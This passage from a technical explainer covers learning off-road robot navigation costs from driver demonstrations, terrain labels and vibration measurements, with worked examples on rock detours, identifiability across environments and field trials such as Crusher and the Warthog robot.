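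Tomov and colleagues tested TreeIRL in simulation and on more than 500 miles of roads in the Las Vegas area, in dense traffic, at traffic lights and with cars cutting in. It achieved the best balance of safety, progress and comfort among the planners they compared. This is good evidence for combining a search with a learned score. But because the search removes most of the dangerous options first, the result is only weak evidence that the score assigns the right cost to dangers. The planner also had only to follow lanes and keep its distance from other traffic, so the tests did not involve choosing a route over unfamiliar ground.

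### When learned costs do transfer

Learned costs can work well in new places, and the inequalities from the rock example show when to expect this. Suppose that, on a new map, a detour avoids k hazard cells at the price of m extra ordinary cells. The detour has the lower total cost if h is greater than m/k. If the demonstrations have established that h lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, then:

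- if m/k is below L, every compatible cost function leads to the detour;
- if m/k is above U, every compatible cost function leads across the hazard;
- if m/k is between L and U, the route depends on which compatible function the algorithm returned.

For rock, L is 4 and there is no U. If a new field offers a detour of 10 extra cells around 3 rock cells, m/k is about 3.3, and the robot will take the detour whether it has learned a cost of 5 or 100. The demonstrations do not settle the choice on the map with the 60-cell detour, where m/k is 26. The learned costs transfer when the new terrain repeats trade-offs that the demonstrations settled, provided that the robot recognises the terrain and the other costs are right.

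Distance from the training site seems to matter less than whether drivers have demonstrated the choices the vehicle faces. A new forest may contain only familiar choices, and TravSUITE's mismatch was almost the same at the second site, where it had no training data, as on the held-out part of the main site. But a single new object on a familiar trail can present a choice that no driver has demonstrated, as the cones did on the main site, where the vehicle failed.

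Crusher provides the best evidence that learned costs can transfer. Silver and colleagues trained LEARCH on a single expert route across a satellite image covering about 300 by 250 m. They then applied the learned costs to new terrain and planned routes between three new pairs of points. The planner behaved much as it had on the training image. This is an illustration with no score, but it is a success from very little data. The new terrain presumably offered similar choices between similar kinds of ground.

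They also tested learned costs on a larger scale, at a site of about 60 km². Routes planned with the learned map had 23% less mismatch with an expert's routes than those planned with a hand-engineered map. The expert was a team member who had not worked directly on the overhead costs. This is still a route-matching score, but two further field experiments used a more independent measure. At each of two test sites, Crusher drove the same course once with each map, and the researchers added up the costs that its onboard perception system had assigned to the ground it crossed.

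| Test site | Map | Distance | Total onboard cost | Highest onboard cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | engineered | 6.49 km | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| One | learned | 6.63 km | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Two | engineered | 5.81 km | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Two | learned | 6.01 km | 17,942 | 100.2 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther but crossed ground with a lower total cost, and it avoided the worst patches. The onboard costs came from the hand-tuned function, so the learned maps were not judged by their own costs. The comparison would still miss a hazard if both functions set its cost too low.

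Learned maps later guided Crusher over more than 600 km of monitored autonomous driving at sites across the United States. Silver and colleagues write that preparing a learned map for a test took an hour or two of drawing example routes, so the team apparently supplied new demonstrations for new sites, and not all of the driving tested transfer. It shows that the method is practical when engineers can retrain it quickly, but not that costs learned once can be used everywhere.

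Crusher's trials also show that detecting unsafe costs can take a lot of driving. The team compared four onboard cost functions over more than 150 km, with 295 legs between waypoints for each function. The published averages work out to 16 emergency stops for the costs learned with the long-range planner alone and 8 for the hand-tuned costs, so a trial on a 1.4 km course would probably have missed the difference.

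## Can demonstrations in more environments settle the costs?

In the earlier fork example, two explanations fit the behavior of an expert who goes left 60% of the time. Either both turns have a low cost (0.51 for left and 0.92 for right), or the right turn has a cost of 9.92 and a large later reward makes up for it.

Suppose a landslide diverts the right-hand track, so that both turns lead to the end of the left-hand track. If both turns have a low cost, the expert still goes right 40% of the time. If the right turn has a cost of 9.92, its destination no longer makes up for that cost, and the expert takes it about once in 12,000 visits. A few more drives through the fork show which explanation is correct.

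This works because a change in the environment alters where actions lead but not their immediate reward. In a single environment, the learner could choose any value v for the future rewards from each state and adjust the immediate rewards to fit. With two environments, the same immediate rewards have to fit both:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Both sides equal r(s,a), and the subscripts mark the two environments. Each action in each state gives one such equation, so a map with 1,000 cells and four moves per cell gives 4,000 equations. The only unknowns are the 2,000 values in v₁ and v₂. Once the learner has solved for these, it can calculate every reward.

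### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. Rolland and colleagues turn "enough" into a test that a computer can run. They put the multipliers of the unknown values into a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. If there are N states, the rank must be 2N − 1, or 1,999 for the map with 1,000 cells. It can't reach 2,000, because a constant shift always remains undetermined. (For a vehicle that stops at its goal, the engineer can fix the constant by setting the cost of being parked to zero.)

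The condition is not hard to meet in small simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. They also tried a 100-cell grid in which moves sometimes go to a random neighbouring cell. Two versions, in which this happened 40% and 20% of the time, differed enough for the reward to be recovered up to a constant.

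The environment can even stay the same if the experts discount the future differently. A reward ten steps ahead keeps 60% of its value with a discount factor of 0.95, but only about a millionth with a factor of 0.25, so a short-sighted expert's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. Their algorithm used the far-sighted expert alone to find a reward that reproduced the expert's policy but differed clearly from the true one. Adding the short-sighted expert let it recover the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. It's hard to get a driver to discount the future more heavily, so for a robot it is more practical to change the terrain.

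A costmap may not need a second environment. Each cell has one cost whichever way the vehicle leaves it, so differences between the expert's moves from a cell can only reflect where they lead. For such rewards, Cao and colleagues prove that one environment with predictable moves is enough if every two states are connected by a chain in which the expert could reach each consecutive pair in one move from the same place. A grid with diagonal moves meets this condition, but one without them does not, which is why the chessboard change described earlier is possible there.

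A single map could in theory reveal the cost of rock, but crossings are too rare to measure. Under the exponential formula with λ = 1, a driver for whom rock costs 100 would cross it about once in 10⁸³ drives when a 16-cell detour is available. Another environment would help measure the cost of rock mainly by having a longer detour, which can make crossing common enough to observe.

### Conditions the driver cannot change

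The weather is exogenous, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the driver does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, demonstrations from any number of experts can't identify the whole reward, even up to a constant. For example, the learner can add 5 to every reward on rainy days and leave the rewards on dry days unchanged. Drivers can't stop the rain, so the extra 5 never affects what they do.

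This change doesn't affect the comparison between rock and grass on a rainy day, so it may do no harm. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether the remaining uncertainty about the reward matters in a particular new environment. If observing an expert there would add no information about the reward, every reward that fits the existing data leads to an optimal policy there. They tried this on a grid where wind pushes the agent an extra step. The reward stayed unidentifiable, but after they observed experts under four different wind patterns, observing more experts added no information. The learned reward then produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

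Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the ambiguity. In a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random, the matrix had a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and investment, they could identify it exactly. Off-road cost functions often have this form too. Assuming that grass has the same cost everywhere removes much of the ambiguity, but it helps only if the features capture what the driver cares about.

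### Environments that barely differ

The learner can still get almost no information from two environments that pass the rank test. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with two states, here called mud and road, and two actions, here called left and right. The expert receives a reward of 1 on the road and 0 in the mud, and the discount factor is 0.9. In environment 1, steering has no effect, and the vehicle has a 75% chance of being in the mud at the next step. In environment 2, the chance is 25%, except that turning left in the mud raises it slightly, say to 26%.

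Here is the matrix. Each row belongs to one state and action, and lists the multipliers of the four unknown values.

| State and action | v₁(mud) | v₁(road) | v₂(mud) | v₂(road) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mud, left | 0.325 | −0.225 | −0.766 | 0.666 |
| mud, right | 0.325 | −0.225 | −0.775 | 0.675 |
| road, left | −0.675 | 0.775 | 0.225 | −0.325 |
| road, right | −0.675 | 0.775 | 0.225 | −0.325 |

The two road rows are the same, and the three distinct rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 3. That equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the pair passes. Each row adds up to zero, so adding the same constant to all four values changes nothing, and no data can remove that constant. If steering had no effect in environment 2 either, the two mud rows would also be the same, the rank would be 2, and the pair would fail.

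The pass therefore depends on a difference of 0.009 between two rows. In environment 2, the expert turns left in the mud 49.8% of the time. An expert with the opposite preference, who loses 1 on the road, would turn left 50.2% of the time. Telling them apart would take roughly 50,000 visits to the mud, so a learner with less data could easily return the reversed reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate that using the reversed reward in a new environment, where steering matters, loses about 4.81. For comparison, earning 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

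Errors in the learner's model of the environments cause the same problem. Rolland and colleagues calculate how accurate the estimated transition probabilities must be for a pass to be trustworthy. By their formula, the error in the mud example must be below about 0.0008.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much the environments differ. In a simplified picture, each expert's behaviour narrows the possible rewards to a line, and the true reward lies where the two lines cross. Shifting one line by 1 moves the crossing point by 1 if the lines meet at a right angle, but by about 57 if they meet at one degree. Principal angles extend this idea to more dimensions. If they are large enough, a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal will also work well under any other dynamics. A single expert is enough if the dynamics change only slightly.

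### Planning for one particular new environment

Sometimes the robot has to work in just one new environment, and the engineer already has data on how vehicles move there. If the engineer estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then plans with it, any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves the equations for the old and new environments together. Its minimax method looks for values that satisfy the equations while also looking for the equations that those values violate most.

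They prove that this removes the first-order effect of errors in solving the old environment's equations. Halving such an error then cuts its effect on the new environment's values to roughly a quarter instead of a half. Errors from limited data on how either environment responds to actions still affect both approaches.

The method makes better use of the demonstrations but does not resolve their ambiguity. Since the demonstrations come from only one environment, v is still free, and Hao and colleagues fix it by having the user specify the average reward in every state. Other choices would fit the demonstrations equally well and could lead to different plans in the new environment. The method's guarantees also depend on the old data covering the places the new plan visits. If the new plan goes through a marsh that the demonstrators avoided, the guarantees become weak or disappear.

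### Choosing detours for the rock

An engineer who can choose the maps needs only a few for a single hazard. Suppose the true relative hazard cost of rock is 20. The direct route, with 8 ordinary cells and 2 rock cells, then has a total cost of 48, so the driver crosses the rock whenever the way round is longer than 48 cells.

| Way round | Driver's choice | Inequality | Range for h so far |
|---|---|---|---|
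| 30 cells | detour | 30 ≤ 8 + 2h | 11 or more |
| 60 cells | crosses the rock | 8 + 2h ≤ 60 | 11 to 26 |
| 44 cells | detour | 44 ≤ 8 + 2h | 18 to 26 |

Three drives have narrowed h to between 18 and 26. The drive on the 60-cell map matters most because it gives an upper bound, which no number of detours could provide. The engineer then chose the 44-cell map because it split the range that remained almost in half. The next map would have 52 cells. The driver would cross the rock there, which would narrow the range to between 18 and 22. This method is called bisection, and each step tests whether h is above or below a value near the middle of the range.

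The choice of maps matters far more than their number. If five maps had detours of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 cells, the driver would take the detour on all of them, and together they would show only that h is at least 6. An engineer who doesn't know where to start can double the detour until the driver crosses and then bisect.

The engineer can leave the rocks in place and change the route around the rock by choosing different start and goal points on the same field, or by taping off the shorter routes past it.

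### Letting the algorithm choose

Bisection works for one unknown number, but a real cost function has many, and one environment may provide information about several of them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes an algorithm that, as it learns, designs the environments for the expert. In one test, the combined demonstrations revealed the locations of all the goal squares and most of the lava squares, but locating the lava is easier than determining its cost.

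*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee for a learner that has a fixed list of environments, picks one in each round, and records the expert there. To choose, the learner calculates how much small changes in the reward would alter the expert's behaviour in each environment. Recordings from an environment can't reveal anything about a change that wouldn't affect behaviour there. The learner picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

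These calculations depend on the reward, which the learner doesn't know yet, so the method starts with a warm-up phase that cycles through all the environments until the reward estimate is good enough to guide the choice.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss in any environment on the list falls roughly in proportion to the number of recordings. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. In an environment that isn't on the list, parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals may add an error that more recordings don't reduce. This is close to what happens when every map on the list has a short way round the rock.

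The method was tested on random problems with 20 states, five actions and a list of 10 environments. After 100 recordings, each learned reward was used in 1,000 environments that were not on the list. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| How the learner chose environments | All pairs about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
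| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When all the environments differed about equally, most of the improvement came from using more than one, and choosing among them carefully added little. Careful choice helped much more when many of the environments were nearly the same, because using each one in turn wastes recordings on near-duplicates. Off-road data are probably closer to this second case, with many ordinary trails and a few informative places.

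The benefit was larger in a test with 100 mazes of 49 cells each. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 recordings to do as well as taking turns did with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up with it after about 60. Active choice performed best without the warm-up, but the proven guarantee applies only to the version with the warm-up.

The algorithm often chose mazes that had no solution. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than any other. A human driver would probably stop and complain, a response the exponential formula does not account for.

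### Asking about what is new or uncertain

Choosing good demonstrations is a burden for the expert, who may not know what the robot has yet to learn. In *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) have the system request a demonstration when it expects to learn about something new to it or something it is uncertain about. In their experiments, the robot then performed better in new situations and needed less of the expert's time.

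Requests based on novelty would probably have helped with the traffic cones in the TravSUITE trial, since the training drives contained none. They would not help with the rock, which is no longer new after the first recording even though its cost is still almost completely undetermined.

Uncertainty is a better guide for the rock, but only if the system measures it correctly. Suppose an engineer trains ten networks on the 16-cell detour and asks for a demonstration wherever their costs disagree. If all ten use the same margin, they may all return a cost close to 5, and the engineer would see little disagreement. A safer method is to plan a route on each candidate map twice, once with the lowest compatible hazard cost and once with a very high one, and ask the driver about the maps where the two routes differ, such as the one with the 60-cell detour.

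### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods assume that the expert has the same costs in every environment. Suppose that rock costs 20 when dry and 40 when wet. If a driver crosses dry rock to avoid a 60-cell detour, the engineer infers that h is at most 26. If the same driver takes a 70-cell detour round wet rock, the engineer infers that h is at least 31. The engineer can tell from the contradiction that something has changed, and can fix the problem by treating wet and dry rock as different terrain. The failure is harder to notice if the wet-rock detour is only 50 cells long. The engineer then infers that h is at least 21, which is consistent with the upper limit of 26 but wrong for dry rock, which costs 20.

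The learner also has to know what the driver's options were. If a map shows a 60-cell way round but the driver knows a 35-cell shortcut, taking the shortcut only shows that h is at least 13.5. A learner that misses the shortcut would conclude that h is at least 26. A driver who doesn't know about an available detour may cross the rock, leading the learner to underestimate the rock's cost.

Bisection is also sensitive to the driver's mistakes, which are most common near the switching point. With λ equal to the cost of 10 ordinary cells, the driver would cross the rock 40% of the time on the 44-cell map, although the detour is slightly better. After one such crossing, bisection would limit h to at most 18, which excludes the true value of 20.

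Repeated drives at several detour lengths solve this problem, even if the engineer doesn't know λ. For any λ, the driver chooses each route half of the time when the two cost the same, which happens at 48 cells if h is 20. Consistent misjudgement is harder to correct. A driver who underestimates every detour by 20% switches at 60 cells instead, and the engineer concludes that h is 26. In the general setting that Villin and colleagues study, an expert who departs from the assumed model also adds an error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour is from optimal.

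Finally, finding an upper bound on h requires a driver who is willing to cross the rock. If the rock is lethal, routes around it of 30, 60, 120 and 240 cells raise the lower bound to 11, 26, 56 and 116 but never give an upper bound. These drives are still useful, because a lower bound of 116 is enough to show that the driver should avoid the rock on any map where doing so takes fewer than 116 extra ordinary cells per rock cell.

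Eventually the detour becomes so long that the driver refuses the trip. The engineer could then ask the driver to draw a route on a map or drive in a simulator, where crossing the rock damages nothing. A crossing there gives an upper bound on the cost the driver has in mind. The driver's estimate may be wrong if nobody has driven this vehicle over such a rock.

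## What do terrain labels and measurements add?

If no driver will cross the rock, an engineer can supply information about the rock itself. Demonstrations reveal costs only through choices between whole routes, whereas a label describes one place. The driver's 16-cell detour showed that the relative hazard cost h is at least 4. Some kinds of label add much more information to that than others.

| Label on the rock | What the engineer knows about h | Route when the way round is 60 cells |
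|---|---|---|
| none | at least 4 | undecided |
| class name, "rock" | at least 4 | undecided |
| "lethal", on a map whose longest detour is 500 cells | above 246 | detour |
| a cost of 20 | exactly 20 | over the rock |

If rock is labeled lethal, the cost of a rock cell, h, doesn't need a precise value. The direct route costs 8 + 2h, which exceeds 500 once h is above 246, and every larger h leads to the same routes. But the threshold depends on the map. If another route crosses 8 ordinary cells and only one rock cell, h has to be above 492 to rule it out.

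A numerical label for the rock fixes h directly, but only when divided by the label for ordinary ground. Suppose a person scores terrain from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard) and gives the rock 0.8. If ordinary ground scores 0.05, h is 16 and the robot drives over the rock on the 60-cell map. If it scores 0.03, h is about 27 and the robot goes around the rock. Few people could say whether grass should score 0.05 or 0.03.

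Class labels identify which cells should share a cost, so a cost learned for one rock can be applied to the others. The labels don't specify what that cost is. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) describes a system that estimates the probability of each class in each cell and still has to learn the costs from demonstrations. Classes can also be too broad to have one cost. Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Does It Feel?* that a vehicle can drive through some bushes but not others.

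### One known reward in every state

Economists have long used numerical labels to remove the ambiguity in rewards. They assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. *Deep PQR* (2020), which brings this assumption to IRL, gives the example of staying out of a market, which earns a firm nothing.

For an expert whose choices vary, the reward was λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where v could be any function. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, then

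v(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[v(s′)]

with the average taken over the states that follow a₀. When γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, and v then gives the reward of every other action. In the fork example, the end of the right-hand track could be worth 0 or 10. Suppose that parking there costs nothing and leaves the vehicle in place. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, v is −log π(park) divided by 0.1. A driver who parks there 37% of the time implies a value of about 10, and one who almost always parks implies a value near 0.

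*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, meaning that it doesn't limit what behaviour the model can explain. But demonstrations in the same environment can't reveal a wrong anchor, because the error only adds potential shaping, which leaves behaviour there unchanged. The error can still mislead the robot in other environments. The method also needs the expert to try every action sometimes, so anchoring the cost of grass doesn't determine the cost of a rock that nobody crosses.

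### The weight between labels and demonstrations

To learn from both sources, an engineer usually adds their losses:

total loss = IRL loss + β × label loss

The weight β sets how much a mismatch with the labels counts. For one recording of the 16-cell detour, the maximum-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(8 − 2h)). If the label loss is ½(h − label)², the lowest total comes at these values of h:

| β | Label says 20 | Label says 2 |
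|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.2 |

A label of 20 determines the learned cost at any weight β, because the recording provides almost no evidence against it. A label of 2 contradicts the recording, so whether the planner reproduces the detour depends on β. If the software sums the IRL loss over recordings, repeated drives reduce the label's influence, as they did with the penalty on h. In a neural network, β can matter even when the label doesn't contradict the recording, because all terrain types share the same parameters.

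Triest and colleagues combine losses in this way in TravSUITE, but their extra loss trains the network to complete the map, not to predict a cost. Their speed labels come closer to a judgement about terrain. The network learns a maximum speed for each cell from the expert's speed and from a target of zero for a small sample of cells the expert did not drive on. In the planner's cost formula, exceeding a cell's limit carries a practically infinite penalty, so a predicted limit of zero would work like a lethal label. But some of the sampled cells must be good ground that the expert had no reason to visit.

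### Treating undriven ground as unknown

Positive-unlabelled learning avoids that mistake. It trains a classifier from examples known to be positive and others that could be either positive or negative. Viswanath and colleagues use it to learn from GPS traces, in these steps:

1. Mark every cell within 5 pixels of a trace as positive, and leave the rest unlabelled.
2. Have the network predict the probability p that a cell belongs to a driven corridor. The loss is −log p if the cell counts as positive and −log(1 − p) if it counts as negative.
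3. Average the positive loss over the marked cells, giving R_P⁺. Average the negative loss over the marked cells and over the unlabelled cells, giving R_P⁻ and R_U⁻.
4. Estimate the share of positives, π, and subtract their part from the unlabelled average: Δ = R_U⁻ − πR_P⁻. What remains estimates the loss on true negatives, although nobody has identified any.
5. Minimise πR_P⁺ + |Δ|.

For example, if π is 0.1, R_U⁻ is 0.4 and R_P⁻ is 2, then Δ is 0.2. If the network memorises the driven cells, R_P⁻ might rise to 5, and Δ would fall to −0.1. An average of non-negative losses cannot be negative, so this value signals overfitting. Without the last step, the network could keep lowering its total loss by growing more confident about cells it has memorised.

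Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) introduced the correction in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. It replaces a negative Δ with zero and, during training, pushes Δ back up. They tested it by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with only 100 labelled positives. The uncorrected method's loss on new digits ended higher than it had been early in training, while the corrected method had the lowest final loss of the methods compared.

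Kiryo and colleagues assume that π is known. It is hard to estimate from the traces alone because, as Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, an unlabeled cell may be negative or may be a positive that nobody selected. If vehicles have driven on 2% of a map, perhaps 4% of the map is passable and they have covered half of that, or perhaps 50% is passable and they have covered a twenty-fifth. Viswanath and colleagues estimate π from the corridors in their training set, which are a better guide to where people drive than to where they could drive.

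Most methods also assume that the labelled examples are a random selection of the positives. Drivers break this assumption by choosing easy ground. Suppose that all grass and 90% of brush is passable, but drivers have covered 20% of the grass and 1% of the brush. A classifier trained on their traces will rate brush far below grass, although brush is nearly as passable. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, found that allowing for such bias improved classifiers even when the way examples were selected was unknown, but allowing for it requires further assumptions.

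A learner that treats undriven cells as unknown cannot establish even the lower bound of 4 for the rock, but it doesn't need a model of the driver.

### Learning a costmap from overhead data

The 1,130 km of traces that Viswanath and colleagues used come from 299 scenes covering about 1,244 km² in all. About two thirds of the driven distance lies more than 5 m from any mapped road or trail. The network takes in satellite images, aerial laser scans and a map of roads, trails and waterways. It predicts a corridor between a given start and goal, and separately outputs the traversability score described earlier, which does not depend on the destination. The planner uses only the score.

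The positive-unlabelled loss trains the corridor output. To shape the traversability score, the researchers add targets for roads and driven ground, described earlier, and three anchors computed from the laser scans:

- Slope: the target is 1 on level ground and falls smoothly, reaching 0.5 at about 30°.
- Height: the target falls where the elevation changes abruptly, as at a ditch or drop-off.
- Intensity: the target equals the strength of the laser's reflection, which is high for trails and bare ground and low for vegetation and water.

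These anchors set hazard costs by a formula that doesn't use drivers' choices. If the score matched the slope target exactly, a 45° rock face would cost 0.79. Ordinary ground would cost 0.019 at a slope of 5° and 0.074 at 10°, so h would be 41 or 11, respectively.

The researchers give each anchor a weight of at most 0.04, compared with 1 for the corridor loss, because the anchors can disagree. For example, a smooth grassy slope might have a slope target of 0.9 and an intensity target of 0.3. The researchers intend the corridor loss to settle such cells, but it acts on the other output and affects the traversability score only through the layers the two outputs share. Only the anchors and the road and trace targets train the score directly, so their weights relative to one another probably matter more than their small size suggests.

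The researchers trained five versions to see what each part contributes, then compared average scores on the 73 pairs of popular and little-used routes. A larger gap between the two kinds of route means the map separates them better.

| Training signals | Gap in score |
|---|---|
| corridor loss only | 0.019 |
| corridor loss, road and trace targets | 0.035 |
| corridor loss, laser anchors | 0.124 |
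| all of them | 0.200 |
| all of them, with a single output | 0.094 |

With the corridor loss alone, the map was nearly uniform away from the driven corridors. Viswanath and colleagues conclude that route supervision is not enough to produce a costmap that reflects terrain. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because no loss acted on the traversability output in that version. A fairer test would apply the corridor loss alone to a single output, but none of the five versions does this. The anchors' contribution is clearer, since adding them to the corridor loss raised the gap from 0.019 to 0.124.

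The researchers then compared the full map with four others on 356 driven trajectories from 20 held-out scenes. The trajectories averaged 412 m in length. For each map, they planned four routes and kept the one closest to the driven route. The distance in the table is the Fréchet distance, the shortest leash that would let a person walk one route and a dog the other without either turning back. The cost ratio is the planned route's average cost per cell divided by the driven route's, and the length ratio compares their lengths.

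| Costmap | Distance from driven route | Cost ratio | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation only | 108.4 m | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Trailblazer | 91.6 m | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| OVerSeeC | 77.5 m | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Hand-designed formula, tuned for each site | 68.4 m | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Full learned map | 61.3 m | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The learned map beat the hand-designed formula by about 10%, without any tuning for individual sites, and came closest on 62.5% of trajectories. The advantage is moderate, and 61 m is still a large deviation for a 412 m route. OVerSeeC bases costs on class names instead. It labels satellite images with a vision-language model and assigns each class a cost according to a written prompt. In this test, the prompt was to prefer roads and trails and to treat quarries, water and dense vegetation as lethal. The resulting routes had less than a quarter of the driven routes' cost per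 cell, because they took shortcuts through terrain that people had avoided.

In the field trials, a large wheeled robot called the Clearpath Warthog drove at up to 2 m/s at two sites that were not in the training data. The learned map supplied waypoints, and a local planner steered between them using onboard sensors. The researchers compared this setup with a human operator and, where it was safe enough, with the local planner alone.

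| Route | Human | With learned map | Local planner alone | Interventions, with map / alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 m | 335 m | 360 m | 0 / 3 |
| 2 | 379 m | 386 m | 392 m | 1 / 2 |
| 3 | 765 m | 810 m | 901 m | 1 / 8 |
| 4 | 195 m | 220 m | 236 m | 0 / 1 |
| 5 | 393 m | 425 m | not run | 2 / – |
| 6 | 1,680 m | 1,714 m | not run | 3 / – |
| 7 | 1,680 m | 1,956 m | not run | 1 / – |

On the first four routes, the learned map reduced the extra distance the robot drove, compared with the human, from 13.9% to 5.5%, and cut interventions from 14 to 2. On route 1, the robot using only its local planner could not detect the flat ground beyond a levee, so it climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to the water. With the map, it went around. These results are good evidence that a robot benefits from an overhead map, but weaker evidence that these particular costs are right, because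 the field trials tested no other overhead map.

The map also had to accept new labels during a drive. On route 6, the robot came to a heap of sand that was missing from the overhead data. The local planner stopped, the software marked the place as high-cost, and the long-range planner found another path.

### Starting from a hand-made cost function

Engineers can also use their knowledge to train the cost network before IRL begins. Maximum-entropy IRL corrects costs mainly near the routes that the driver or the planner takes, so a network learns little about the rest of the map. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) therefore first trained the network to copy a hand-made costmap, which gives a target for every cell, and then refined it with IRL. They used 25,000 demonstration samples of driving in the centre of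 Milton Keynes, collected from 13 drivers.

The hand-made rule treated a cell as an obstacle if the heights of its laser points varied too much. It could mistake slopes and underpasses for obstacles and miss stairs. In the paper's examples, the refined network handled slopes and stairs correctly and captured some obstacles that a network trained only on demonstrations had missed. It also predicted human routes slightly better, with a mismatch of 0.182, compared with 0.218 for the network trained only on demonstrations and 0.286 for the hand-made rule.

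With this method, the engineer's guess is the default for a hazard like the rock, much as the starting cost was in LEARCH. Wulfmeier and colleagues also stopped training early, which would tend to preserve the guess.

### Vibration as a measured cost

A vehicle can also measure how rough the ground is by driving over it. Guaman Castro and colleagues compute a cost from the strength of vertical vibration between 1 and 30 Hz, then train a network to predict it from camera images, heights and speed. They chose this frequency range by comparing measurements with human ratings of 220 five-second drives. The correlation was 0.66, so vibration accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the ratings.

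Measuring the cost as the vehicle crosses the rock gives a value for h without any detours, but that value depends on speed. On one 200 m trail, the measured cost rose from 0.038 at 3 m/s to 0.106 at 10 m/s. Suppose the rock measures 0.6 at 3 m/s. Then h is about 16 if the vehicle also drives the trail at 3 m/s, but under 6 if it drives the trail at 10 m/s and slows down for the rock, as a sensible driver would.

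Vibration also measures only one kind of harm. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) notes that neither vibration nor traction directly tracks energy use, and a sharp stone can puncture a tyre without shaking the vehicle much. In *Mars Traversability Prediction*, Xie, Yun and colleagues (2025) found that removing colour from the images barely affected how well their network predicted costs measured by a simulated Mars rover. They attribute this partly to limited data and partly to labels that mostly reflect the shape of the ground.

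The most serious limit is that measurements exist only where the vehicle has driven. Xie and colleagues planned their rover's routes to avoid craters and cliffs, so the worst terrain has no measured cost. Guaman Castro and colleagues add a separate rule that makes objects lethal above a height threshold, set at 1.5 m in some trials and 0.5 m in others. With this combination, the three courses required 3, 6 and 7 interventions, compared with 7, 9 and 11 using a map of obstacles alone.

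Other systems fill the same gap by hand. In a simulated forest, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (*Learning-based Traversability Costmap for Autonomous Off-road Navigation*, 2024) gave the worst score to every terrain class the robot could not cross. Their robot reached its goal in 97% of trials, compared with 70% for a vibration-based method that headed straight for the goal without considering obstacles. The methods differed in other ways, so the hand-made labels may not explain the whole improvement.

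*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle that learns roughness as it drives and needs only one human label, a click on a tree. The software permanently stores that tree as very rough, so similar-looking trees also get a high cost. It treats objects unlike anything in its reference images as lethal. Over five laps, the vehicle needed 3 or 4 interventions, depending on how much roughness the researchers allowed, while an IRL system needed 4 and the method of Guaman Castro and colleagues needed 19. The IRL system drove faster, which caused some of its interventions. SALON's roughness measure also depends partly on human judgement, because the researchers tuned its formula to match a passenger's scores.

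More recent work spreads these measurements over larger areas. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, use regression to extend costs from driven areas to a whole satellite map. They also use elevation data to mark steep slopes as lethal, because cliffs may not show in the images. *STONE Dataset* (2026) instead describes the typical shape of driven ground statistically and looks for similar shapes elsewhere. Ground outside the chosen range is unfamiliar but not necessarily costly.

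### When a label is wrong or belongs to another vehicle

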